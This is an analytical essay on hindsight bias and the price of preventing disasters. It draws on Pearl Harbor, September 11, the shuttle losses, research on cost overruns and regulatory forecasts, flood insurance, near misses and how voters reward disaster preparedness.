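Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on December 7, 1941, fits his argument better. Roberta Wohlstetter's book on it, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, distinguishes between signals, which are clues to what an enemy will do, and noise, which is the irrelevant or misleading information around them. Anyone could pick out the signals after the attack, but beforehand they were mixed with evidence for other dangers, and the same message could fit several of them.

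In January 1941, the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan was planning a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and naval intelligence didn't believe it. In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships were in each. American codebreakers read the request some weeks later. Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships in Manila, Panama and other ports, so an officer could take the request for ordinary, if unusually thorough, spying, even though it looks damning now.

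Much of the best evidence pointed to targets other than Hawaii. By late November, Japanese troop convoys were moving south, and Washington sent its Pacific commanders a war warning that listed the Philippines, Thailand, Malaya and Borneo as likely targets. Some officials had also expected an attack on the Soviet Union. Calling all of this noise is a little misleading, because Japan did attack Malaya and the Philippines within hours of the raid on Hawaii.

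The historian David Kahn disputed Wohlstetter's emphasis on noise. He thought the main problem was that the Americans had too few real signals, since no message they had intercepted mentioned a raid on Pearl Harbor. If he was right, more of the other dangers looked at least as serious as that one, which strengthens Yudkowsky's argument.

Acting on every warning would have put a heavy strain on aircraft and people in Hawaii alone. The Navy didn't have enough long-range patrol aircraft to search the ocean in all directions every day, and it needed the ones it had for training and for the war it expected. A full alert also wore people out. The Army had held one in Hawaii for weeks in the summer of 1940 without an attack coming.

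Precautions can also work against each other, and the total of their prices doesn't reflect this. Walter Short, the Army's commander in Hawaii, responded to the war warning by guarding against sabotage. His men parked their aircraft close together so that sentries could watch them, which made the aircraft easier to destroy from the air. He couldn't also have dispersed them to protect against an air raid, whatever his budget.

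Still, some useful measures would have cost little compared with the fleet. The Army ran its new radar stations for only a few hours a day. One detected the approaching aircraft that morning, but the officer who took the report assumed they were American bombers due from California. Longer radar watches, a better way of checking such reports and more ammunition beside the guns would have helped against an air raid from any direction. Wohlstetter's evidence shows that preventing surprise would have been very expensive, but not that reducing the damage would have been.

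### September 11

Yudkowsky wrote that soon after September 11, 2001, he expected someone to find minor intelligence warnings, "and then the hindsight will begin". A reader of his post pointed out that the official inquiry had been wary of this. Chapter 11 of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, which draws on Wohlstetter, opens by acknowledging that hindsight makes the path to what happened clear and obscures everything else. The commissioners still concluded that the government had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Another of Yudkowsky's readers thought "failure of imagination" was not a useful finding.

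That is unfair to the chapter, which goes on to describe what imagination would have required. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence analysts had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. They worked out how an enemy might attack, listed the signs that preparations would leave, collected information on those signs and defended against the most dangerous possibilities. The commissioners found that nobody had applied this method to hijacked aircraft used as weapons, although officials had occasionally discussed the idea. They were criticizing the failure to follow a procedure rather than the failure to notice a clue, and one can make that criticism without knowing which plot succeeded.

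There were many serious warnings in 2001. An earlier inquiry by Congress counted at least 33 intercepted communications between May and July that suggested an imminent terrorist attack. None included a place, a date or a method. Most of the intelligence pointed to targets abroad. On August 6, the president's daily intelligence briefing mentioned about 70 FBI investigations related to Osama bin Laden, the leader of al Qaeda.

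Each of the railway's 400 cracks was a separate danger that needed its own repair, but many of the reports concerned the same organisation. Together, those reports gave more reason to expect an al Qaeda attack without making it much more expensive to prepare for one.

A few clues were more specific. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested looking into bin Laden's followers at flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an Islamist extremist who was taking flying lessons. The CIA had known since early 2000 about two al Qaeda associates who would become hijackers, but did not get them onto a watch list until late August 2001. Following up every suspicious flight student would have taken a lot of agents, but adding names to a list took much less work. The State Department's list of terrorist suspects already had about 61,000 names, while the aviation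 authorities' list of people to keep off aeroplanes had 12.

Critics of the commission have disagreed about how useful these clues were. Richard Posner, a federal judge, wrote in a 2004 review of its report that no government can survey every possible disaster and act to prevent each one, which is close to Yudkowsky's argument. He thought the attack succeeded mainly because it was new, and that the commissioners' own narrative fitted this explanation better than their proposals did. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, blamed the agencies in *Spying Blind* (2007) and counted 23 occasions when the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot.

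The complaint about the railway's reporters also applies to Zegart's 23 occasions. She could find them because she knew which men to look for, and her count doesn't include similar leads that went nowhere. But Posner's argument is weaker for measures that didn't depend on finding the right men. Hijacking was an old and common crime, and a government could have made cockpits harder to enter without foreseeing suicide attacks on buildings. September 11 supports Yudkowsky on uncovering this particular plot, but much less on watch lists and cockpit doors.

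### Can criticism after the event be valid?

Andrew, the reader who doubted the Martian warnings, also objected that a criticism may be right even when hindsight bias could explain it. He wouldn't let the American intelligence agencies "off the hook" for that reason alone, though he admitted to knowing almost nothing about them. He wrote that groups make mistakes and that, with better organisation, they could have anticipated some of them.

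Yudkowsky replied that it is easy to talk about mistakes people could have anticipated, "yet somehow, they don't seem to be anticipated". This isn't a good answer. When people anticipate a mistake and correct it, no disaster follows and nobody holds an inquiry, so the disasters we know about are a biased sample. Challenger is also a counterexample, since Boisjoly described the failure in writing six months beforehand. Yudkowsky's other point, the cost of following up every warning that looked equally serious, is a better defence. Criticism can still be valid if the record shows that few other warnings looked as serious.

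### Box-cutters, doors and other lessons

The ban on box-cutters is an example of the overly specific lessons that Yudkowsky criticised. The hijackers used small blades, but their plan depended on crews and passengers expecting an ordinary hijacking, in which cooperation was the safest course. That expectation disappeared within hours. Passengers on the fourth aircraft, United 93, learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back. American airport security continued to respond to specific methods of attack. Screeners began checking shoes after a man tried to set off a shoe bomb in December 2001, and restricted liquids after police uncovered a liquid-explosives plot in 2006.

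A specific response to an attack can be sensible. Other attackers learn that the method works, which makes it more likely to be used again, and banning small knives is a small burden. But it is a mistake to guard only against the method already used.

Regulators also made airlines fit reinforced cockpit doors, which protect the pilots whatever weapon a hijacker has. Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated in 2008 that the doors cost about $40 million a year, or roughly $800,000 for each life saved, compared with $180 million per life for armed air marshals. They assumed that without the new security measures, an attack as deadly as September 11 would happen once every ten years, and they credited the doors with preventing a sixth of the deaths. If such attacks would happen only once a century, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved, which is still close to what American regulators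 commonly accept. The doors were thus a broad precaution that was also fairly cheap, which Yudkowsky's argument gives little reason to expect.

The cockpit doors have also contributed to a disaster. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The captain couldn't get back in because the door was designed to keep hijackers out. Stewart and Mueller's figures predate the crash and don't include such cases.

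Governments made broader changes too. The United States put airport screening under a federal agency, created the Department of Homeland Security and a national centre for counterterrorism, and appointed a director to coordinate its intelligence agencies. Whether or not these changes were good value, they addressed more than the threat from box-cutters. People seem able to draw both specific and general lessons from the same disaster.

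After the Challenger disaster, NASA redesigned the shuttle's booster joints to keep them from opening, and added a third O-ring and heaters. It also re-examined every critical part of the shuttle and gave crews a way to bail out while the shuttle was gliding, although this would not have saved Challenger's crew.

Feynman's recommendations were more general still. He found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. According to a safety officer's records, 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about one in 24. Feynman accepted that a mature design prepared with special care would do better, but he saw no basis for the managers' figure. He wanted NASA, which had been aiming for 24 flights a year, to be honest with the public about the risk and to propose only schedules it could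 meet. When a reader asked whether Feynman had fallen for hindsight bias, Yudkowsky said no. He thought Feynman had tried to describe the policy needed to prevent all problems of that level, instead of asking why nobody had fixed the O-rings or proposing a "Low Temperature Testing Board".

NASA's review of its critical parts shows how a general lesson can go wrong. The number of parts in the two most critical categories, Criticality 1 and 1R, rose from 2,369 to an estimated 4,686, partly because new rules counted components separately. The count for the main engine pumps rose from 8 to 67. The National Research Council feared that so many entries would make the list less credible and keep senior managers from examining any of them properly.

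In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had knocked a hole in its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles before without causing a disaster, and managers who discussed the damage during the flight expected it to require extra repairs after landing. This was another case of the normalization of deviance. Columbia had launched with 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems, twice as many as Challenger, according to a newspaper count cited in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. NASA then removed the obsolete and unnecessary waivers. Wayne Hale, a deputy manager of the programme, said the remaining ones would keep managers' attention on "our real problems".

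## Do prevention measures usually cost more or less than forecast?

Large construction projects usually cost more than forecast, while safety and environmental rules more often cost less. Researchers can compare forecast and actual costs only when a project or rule goes ahead. Rockwell's forecast of $292 million for a detachable crew cabin can't be checked this way, because NASA never bought the cabin. These comparisons are evidence about the price of precautions, not about the miscounting that concerned Yudkowsky.

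### The planning fallacy and large projects

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, thought people fall into it by imagining the steps of their own plan instead of asking how similar plans turned out. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, 37 students predicted when they would finish their theses. On average they expected to need 34 days and took 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days.

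Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has spent more than 20 years collecting their forecasts and final costs. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) analysed 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They had cost figures for 1,603 projects and benefit figures, such as passenger numbers, for 786. They compared each final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate officials had when they decided to build. The last column of the table divides one average by the other to show roughly how far the forecasts exaggerated the ratio of benefits to costs.

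| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Average benefit compared with forecast | Benefit-cost ratio too high by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96% | −11% | 120% |
| Rapid bus lines | 6 | 41% | −58% | 236% |
| Rail | 264 | 40% | −34% | 112% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% | −19% | 68% |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% | −6% | 45% |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% | −1% | 37% |
| Bridges | 49 | 32% | −4% | 38% |
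| Roads | 869 | 24% | −4% | 29% |

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that forecasts typically exaggerate benefit-cost ratios by 50 to 200%, depending on the type of project. Based on a rough calculation from their own averages, this range seems too high for half of the types, including roads, which make up more than half of the projects with cost data. Averaging the individual ratios could give a different result. The cost overruns are more consistent. No type cost less than forecast on average, and overruns were no smaller in recent projects than in old ones. For the 327 projects with both kinds of data, extra benefits made up for extra costs only about a fifth of the time. One of these exceptions was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than forecast but had benefits 90% higher than forecast.

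These errors matter a great deal to a finance ministry, but they are small compared with the error of counting one railway repair instead of 400. If the repairs overran by 32%, the average for bridges, strengthening all 400 bridges would cost $52.8 million instead of $40 million. A few projects cost many times their forecast, though, so an organisation that buys only one large precaution can overrun by much more than 32%.

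### Where to start measuring

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two researchers in construction management, criticized Flyvbjerg's method in 2018 for comparing the final bill with the early estimate. Planners often change what they are building between the decision to go ahead and the signing of a contract, so this comparison treats the cost of a larger project as an error in the estimate. Overruns measured from the contract are much smaller. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also disputed Flyvbjerg's claim that planners often lie.

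Flyvbjerg replies that an estimate made after the decision can't have influenced it. He and his colleagues also say that some rival studies mix figures with different starting points and drop extreme cases without good reason. Flyvbjerg and Bester call this "junk science" and left such studies out of their dataset. Leaving them out may be sound, but it means Flyvbjerg's team decided which studies to exclude in a dispute about its own work.

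For someone deciding whether to buy a precaution, the early estimate is the right baseline for measuring an overrun, because the buyer will have to pay for whatever the planners add later. But if the planners make a flood barrier two metres taller, the public gets a better barrier, and the overrun exaggerates how wrong the planners were about the price of the original design.

Other critics object that Flyvbjerg measures benefits in the first year of use, when traffic may still be growing. He replies that projects with a poor first year rarely catch up. Five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year, and it still hadn't reached that forecast after 20 years. This defence is reasonable for a railway tunnel, but a flood barrier may do nothing visible for decades before it stops a city from flooding. The figures on benefits are therefore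 a much weaker guide to precautions than the figures on costs.

### Storing nuclear waste

Most of the projects in the dataset move people or supply power, but a store for nuclear waste exists mainly to prevent harm. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a study from Flyvbjerg's consultancy, Oxford Global Projects, examined the cost of such stores to assess Switzerland's plan for a deep underground repository. The median cost overrun was 40% for 11 stores for high-level waste and 73% for 11 stores for less radioactive waste.

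The consultants combined these 22 stores with 194 nuclear power stations into one reference class. Half of the projects overran by more than 67%, and a fifth by more than 202%. On that basis, the Swiss repository would have a 50% chance of costing more than about CHF 14 billion and a 20% chance of exceeding about CHF 25 billion. The official estimate was CHF 12 billion.

But power stations make up nine-tenths of that reference class. The consultants included them because they found no statistically significant difference between the overruns of power stations and waste stores, but with so few stores they could easily have missed a real one. The repository will hold high-level waste, and it resembles a deep mine. The 20 deep mines in the study had a median overrun of zero. The consultants' figures imply a cost of about CHF 8.3 billion before allowing for overruns. Adding 40%, the typical overrun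 for high-level stores, gives nearly CHF 12 billion, about the same as the official estimate. The warning that costs could go far higher is still reasonable, since no country had enough experience with this design for a good comparison. But the foundation that commissioned the study had already called for a much larger safety margin, and the choice of reference class supported its case.

### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

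The operators of Switzerland's nuclear plants prepare the cost forecast that determines how much they must pay into the disposal fund. They may no longer exist when the final bill arrives, and the public would then have to cover any shortfall. This gives them a reason to prefer a low forecast, but it isn't evidence that they gave a dishonest one.

Flyvbjerg and Bester describe talking to the head of a company whose high-speed rail line had gone far over budget. He blamed delays, difficult ground and rising prices. They replied that these are all common on such projects, so the real cause was that his planners had failed to allow for them, either because they were too optimistic or because they misrepresented the cost on purpose.

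Some planners clearly understate costs on purpose. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, describe how Robert Moses, who ran New York's public works for decades, routinely gave legislators low figures and asked for more money once construction had begun. More recently, executives pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about the cost of two reactors in South Carolina. In many other cases, even the planners may not know whether they are making an honest mistake or misleading others. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, suspect that motivated reasoning often plays a large part, with people who want a project to go ahead coming to sincerely believe figures that favour it.

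Overruns can also occur when every forecaster is honest and right on average. Suppose a city compares ten designs for a flood barrier, each of which would actually cost $100 million. The engineers' estimates range from $80 million to $120 million. The city picks the design with the lowest estimate, pays $100 million and records an overrun of 25%. Economists call this the winner's curse. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that their data have a similar problem, because officials are more likely to approve projects with underestimated costs. The size of an overrun therefore doesn't reveal anyone's motives.

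Cost overruns are not inevitable. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1972 study of American federal water projects, whose costs varied widely but tended to be lower than forecast.

### Rules that cost less than forecast

Governments also prevent harm by regulating what others do. Harrington and colleagues compared regulators' cost forecasts for 25 rules with detailed estimates made later. Most of the rules came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces. The researchers counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the later estimate. The journal version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), covered 28 rules. The total cost was lower than forecast for half of them and higher for only three.

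Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, summarises several later reviews. The table adds three of them to the 2000 results.

| Review | Rules | Cost less than forecast | Near forecast | Cost more than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 11 near or unclear | 3 |
| US Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
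| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 (United Kingdom) | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2006 (European Union) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The reviews are not independent, since the Office of Management and Budget took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. Its review found a much more even split between overestimates and underestimates of cost than theirs did.

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, doubts that these counts show any bias. A rule's total cost is the cost per factory times the number of factories. If regulators are unsure of both numbers, there is a small chance that both will be high and the total very large, which pulls up the average. In one of his examples, 59% of the possible totals are below the average, so a correct forecast of the average would turn out too high 59% of the time. In the Office of Management and Budget's review, 16 of the 28 inaccurate forecasts were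 too high, or 57%, which is close to his example. In the 2000 study, 14 of 17 were too high, or 82%, which is harder to explain this way.

Simpson also tested 18 rules for which he could find both a forecast of the total cost and a later figure, and found no significant bias in the forecasts. His sample was so small that he could have got this result even if rules cost a fifth less than forecast on average. The results show more clearly that individual forecasts were inaccurate, ranging from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times as much.

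More recent work has weakened the claim that regulators greatly overestimate costs. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018), 34 comparisons suggest only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. One exception was a rule that required fuel companies to use more biofuel. In 2013 and 2014, the price of the credits they needed rose to as much as 1,400% above the EPA's cost estimate. Speculation probably explains some of that gap, but typical prices were also well above the estimate, partly because advanced biofuels took longer to develop than the agency had assumed.

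The agency has checked some of its own forecasts too. EPA (2014) published four case studies and reported that a lack of detailed cost data had often limited them. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) draws on 28 studies of 13 EPA rules, and two of its authors work at the agency. Few of those studies measured a rule's total cost. The studies were more informative about how firms complied, which for nearly 70% of the rules differed substantially from what the agency had expected.

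### Innovation, compliance and industry figures

Firms often find a cheaper way to comply than forecast. In 1974, OSHA restricted workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. Within a year, a company was selling a process that removed more of the gas and also improved production. Direct costs came to 20–25% of the forecast. Some solutions need no new technology. When the government was setting a limit for a toxic chemical in cattle, officials expected farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices and destroyed three.

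Other rules cost less than forecast because people did less than the forecast assumed. OSHA's rule on coke ovens cost industry far less in total than the agency had forecast, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. Each unit of pollution they did remove cost more than expected. Similarly, if the railway had forecast $40 million for 400 bridge repairs but stopped after 200 at $120,000 each, it would have spent only $24 million, even though each repair cost $20,000 more than forecast.

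This explains much of the gap between forecast and actual totals. In the 1999 version of the study, four of the 12 rules that cost less than forecast were carried out substantially differently from how the regulator had planned, and three of those four cost more per unit than forecast. For EPA and OSHA rules generally, the regulators overestimated the cost per unit about as often as they underestimated it, but they consistently overestimated it for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits.

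Regulators also depend on industry for much of their information, and companies that oppose a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost. Simpson describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges that looked mainly at industry estimates for 12 rules. All 12 were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. Firms can also overestimate without meaning to, because they have little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest solution before they know what the final rule will require. When a regulator's estimate is too low, companies complain loudly, but nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high, so more of the high estimates go uncorrected.

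### The ozone layer

The best-known example of a precaution that cost less than forecast is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents, but the chemicals damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to reduce them.

Harrington and colleagues rely on a 1997 study by James Hammitt, who compared what happened with two forecasts, one published by RAND, a research institute, in May 1986 and the other by the EPA in August 1988. Hammitt judged the actual cost by the price of CFCs, which rose as the American government issued fewer permits for them. A company will replace a kilogram of CFCs if it can do so for less than the price, so the price shows the cost of the most expensive replacement anyone has had to make.

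At $6 to $8 per kilogram, use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main refrigerants and foaming agents, was 40% to 60% below the level RAND had forecast without controls. Cuts of that size cost less than RAND had expected, in large part because of a replacement called HFC-134a, which nobody knew how to produce commercially in 1986. By the early 1990s, it was in most new American car air conditioners. RAND was roughly right about the solvent CFC-113, which companies replaced mainly by using other solvents or changing their production processes.

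The second forecast, unlike the first, was too low. By 1988, companies had spent two years searching intensively for substitutes, and the EPA expected the phase-out to be much cheaper. The more pessimistic of the forecast's two versions was still about right for the cuts of 1990 and 1991. Hammitt attributes some of the error to governments' later decision to speed up the phase-out.

The ozone case therefore counts as costing less than forecast only if we start from the 1986 forecast. Harrington and colleagues used that forecast because it had more influence on the American decision to sign the Protocol. Flyvbjerg gives the same reason for starting from the decision to build. Their choice is defensible, but the companies might not have found the substitutes so soon without those two years of warning. If governments had imposed the same cuts in 1986, the cost would probably have been closer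 to RAND's forecast.

### Why the two records differ

Harrington and colleagues point out that a builder and the agency that hires it both want the project to go ahead, so neither gains from a high estimate. A regulated company does gain from one, because it usually wants to stop or weaken the rule. If these interests affect estimates this much, regulatory programmes that also pay for construction should tend to cost more than forecast, and they do. One example is Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, which was originally meant for a few large sites and grew into an enormous undertaking.

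New technology seems to reduce the cost of rules but not of public works. This is probably partly because a rule often sets a result and lets thousands of firms look for the cheapest way to achieve it, and other firms can then copy the best method. A city that is halfway through a tunnel has few alternatives, and it has to finish the tunnel to get any use from it, whatever the cost. A factory can install only half the required equipment and risk being caught by an inspector.

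The construction record is thus the better guide for flood barriers, waste repositories, emergency shelters and other precautions built to a particular design, and the first estimate for these is usually too low. The regulatory record is the better guide for pollution limits and product standards, as long as firms can choose how to comply and have time to develop alternatives. In those cases, the first estimate is often about right or too high. A rule that requires a particular technology is more like a construction project, especially if the technology doesn't exist yet, as with the advanced biofuels. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein warn officials not to approve very expensive rules on the assumption that innovation will make them affordable.

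A ban can cost more or less than forecast, depending on the substitutes. When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, it correctly predicted what farmers would use instead, but those products worked much less well than it expected. The ban cost more than forecast, and the agency allowed aldicarb again in some places.

Neither record covers what people lose by delaying a technology or giving up one that nothing can replace. Regulators' forecasts omit most such losses, including discouraged investment and inventions that nobody makes, and later studies usually omit them too. A forecast can therefore match the recorded cost of a rule and still miss much of its cost to society. In two economic models from 1990, the long-run cost of American regulation was 30 to 50% more than companies spent complying with it.

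## Why is prevention undervalued before a disaster and after it succeeds?

Before a disaster, many people turn down protection even when it is cheap. Yudkowsky writes in his chapter that people refuse flood insurance even when heavy subsidies bring its price far below the average loss it covers. He cites no source, but American figures are consistent with his claim. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) cites research showing that only 20 to 27% of households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance between 1992 and 1997, although the government subsidised the premiums on many older houses.

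Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $200,000 of damage. The average yearly loss is $2,000, so a policy that costs $1,000 a year is a bargain. An owner who treats 1% as zero will turn it down, but might reconsider on hearing that the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 26%.

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Mark Pauly argued in 2004 that finding out the probability of a disaster and the price of insurance takes effort, and that people who suspect the risk is tiny don't try to find out. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that behavioural economists widely accept that people insure too little against rare, severe losses. He lists several possible causes, including optimism about one's own chances and rounding very small probabilities down to zero. Trout works for an insurance company and argues that insurers could correct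 these mistakes, so he has an interest in the claim, but most of the research he cites comes from academics.

The bias doesn't affect everyone in the same way. Some people give a very small probability far too much weight instead of ignoring it, and anxious people tend to buy the insurance that confident people refuse. Some of those who refuse may be reasoning well, because they expect the government to help if their house floods. American federal relief rose from 11 cents per dollar of disaster damage in the years before the 1988 election to 59 cents in the years before the 2004 election. So a low rate of insurance is weaker evidence of a mistake than it first appears.

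### The worst flood so far

People who do think about floods may prepare only for the kind they have seen. In a 1962 study that Yudkowsky quotes, the geographer Robert Kates described people on flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience". The floods they had recently lived through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about.

If the climate and the river stay the same and each year's highest water is independent of the last, someone who has lived beside a river for 30 years has an even chance of seeing a flood in the next 30 that is worse than any they have seen. This is because the worst flood in any 60-year period is as likely to come in the second half as in the first.

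Protection against small floods can increase total flood damage. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 book by Ian Burton, Kates and Gilbert White, who reported that dams and levees made floods rarer but also made people feel safe enough to take fewer precautions. The damage from each flood then rose so much that average yearly damage increased. For example, if a levee cuts floods from one every ten years to one every hundred, but new building behind it raises the damage per flood from $1 million to $20 million, average yearly damage doubles from $100,000 to $200,000. A planner who counts only the floods the levee stops will overestimate its value.

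### Near misses

A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city could frighten residents or reassure them. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions at Georgetown University, call such an event a near miss, meaning that it could well have ended in disaster but didn't, largely by luck.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager running a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that only luck had saved it. Those who read about the near miss rated the manager much the same as those who read about the success. This is a form of outcome bias. An organisation that praises a manager who was rescued by luck has little reason to look for what nearly went wrong.

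In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group took more risks, even though the paragraph gave them little reason to think the danger was smaller, since they already had the failure data.

Without such data, people can reasonably take some comfort from escaping harm. Suppose a homeowner thinks a certain kind of storm has either a 40% or a 10% chance of wrecking her house, and considers the two equally likely, so she estimates the risk at 25%. After one such storm leaves the house standing, her estimate should fall to 22%. If she stops boarding up her windows because of that one storm, she has probably lowered her estimate too far.

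Later experiments showed that people's response to a near miss depends on its details. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm, and others about one that had done obvious damage. Those who read about the harmless hurricane were less likely to protect themselves than people who had read about no earlier storm, but those who read about the damage were not. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin looked at similar choices about a household, a cruise and an oil rig, and set out when a near miss leads to complacency and when it leads to action.

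In *Close encounters*, her summary of this work, Dillon says that people who see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions than people who see it as one they avoided. She thinks near misses change how dangerous the hazard feels but leave people's estimates of its likelihood much the same. If she is right, repeating the correct probability to residents won't help much, and they may instead need to hear what the last storm could have done to them.

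According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, professional risk experts also behaved less protectively after near misses in a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin. NASA's growing tolerance of O-ring damage on the shuttle is a real-world example.

One research group ran nearly all of these experiments, mostly with imagined hazards, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a study of California's 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, which found that residents who had escaped serious damage tended to assume the aftershocks would do little harm. But *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of Irish agricultural students, reviews research in which near misses made some farmers more careful and others less careful. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996 after many people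 there had evacuated. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation was only a minor factor in their decisions about whether to leave again.

Organisations can also learn to notice near misses. Peter Madsen and his colleagues examined faults on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed the project's importance and when they stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. Near misses matter for the cost of prevention because they can help to distinguish a dangerous fault from hundreds of others with the same grade. Organisations that treat near misses as successes lose this low-cost evidence.

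### When nothing happens

People who do pay for prevention may get no thanks. Anyone can add up what a precaution cost, but its benefit is a disaster that didn't happen and might not have happened anyway. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, called prevention "a silent and thankless activity" in a 2005 paper that Yudkowsky quotes, and added that people may prefer to reward visible heroism. In *The Black Swan* (2007), he imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before September 11, 2001. The law prevents the attacks, so nobody learns what it achieved, and the airlines resent the expense.

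The rarer a disaster is, the longer the benefit of preventing it stays hidden. Suppose a railway has been losing one bridge a year on average. If it repairs all its bridges and then goes three years without a collapse, the repairs have probably worked, because without them there would be only about a 5% chance of three such years. For a disaster with a 1% chance each year, it would take about 300 years without one to provide equally strong evidence that a precaution works. After ten such years, the public has learned almost nothing about whether it works, because the chance of ten years without a disaster was already 90% without the precaution.

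Engineers can test a precaution without waiting for a disaster, for example by loading a repaired bridge until it bends or attacking a cockpit door with an axe. These tests show whether the precaution would work, but not how often anyone would have needed it.

### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters reward prevention by comparing federal disaster spending with votes in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in the vote.

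Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Across the country, that is roughly $27,000 of relief for each additional vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so the possibility that a later president finishes a project doesn't explain well why voters fail to reward it. Low visibility doesn't explain it well either, because large projects, which people should notice more easily, did no better. For relief, who received the money seemed to matter. Voters rewarded payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not money for clearing debris and other shared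 needs. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra couldn't tell whether voters would reward it if more of it did.

The table shows federal spending per person over the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars. The last column adds firefighting grants, which grew sharply after September 11 and were mostly meant for dealing with terrorism.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness | Preparedness with firefighting grants |
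|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness spending prevented. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage in the next cycle, about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore prevented $7.37 of damage in a single four-year cycle. Because preparedness projects keep protecting people after that, Healy and Malhotra added the benefits from later cycles, discounted by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear. This brought the total to about $15 of damage prevented per dollar spent.

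That figure is much less certain than it sounds, since the margin of error in the main result implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, presumably including the most urgent, so the next dollar would probably prevent less damage. But the estimate includes only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved would be an extra benefit.

Their estimate matters for Yudkowsky's argument because it includes the cost of false alarms. They compared the damage avoided with all preparedness spending, including spending in places where no disaster came. The spending they counted is therefore closer to the cost of a general policy than to the cost of a single fix, and the policy still saved several times what it cost. But the government had not acted on every warning. The result shows that the country could have afforded more prevention of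 floods and storms, but not how much more.

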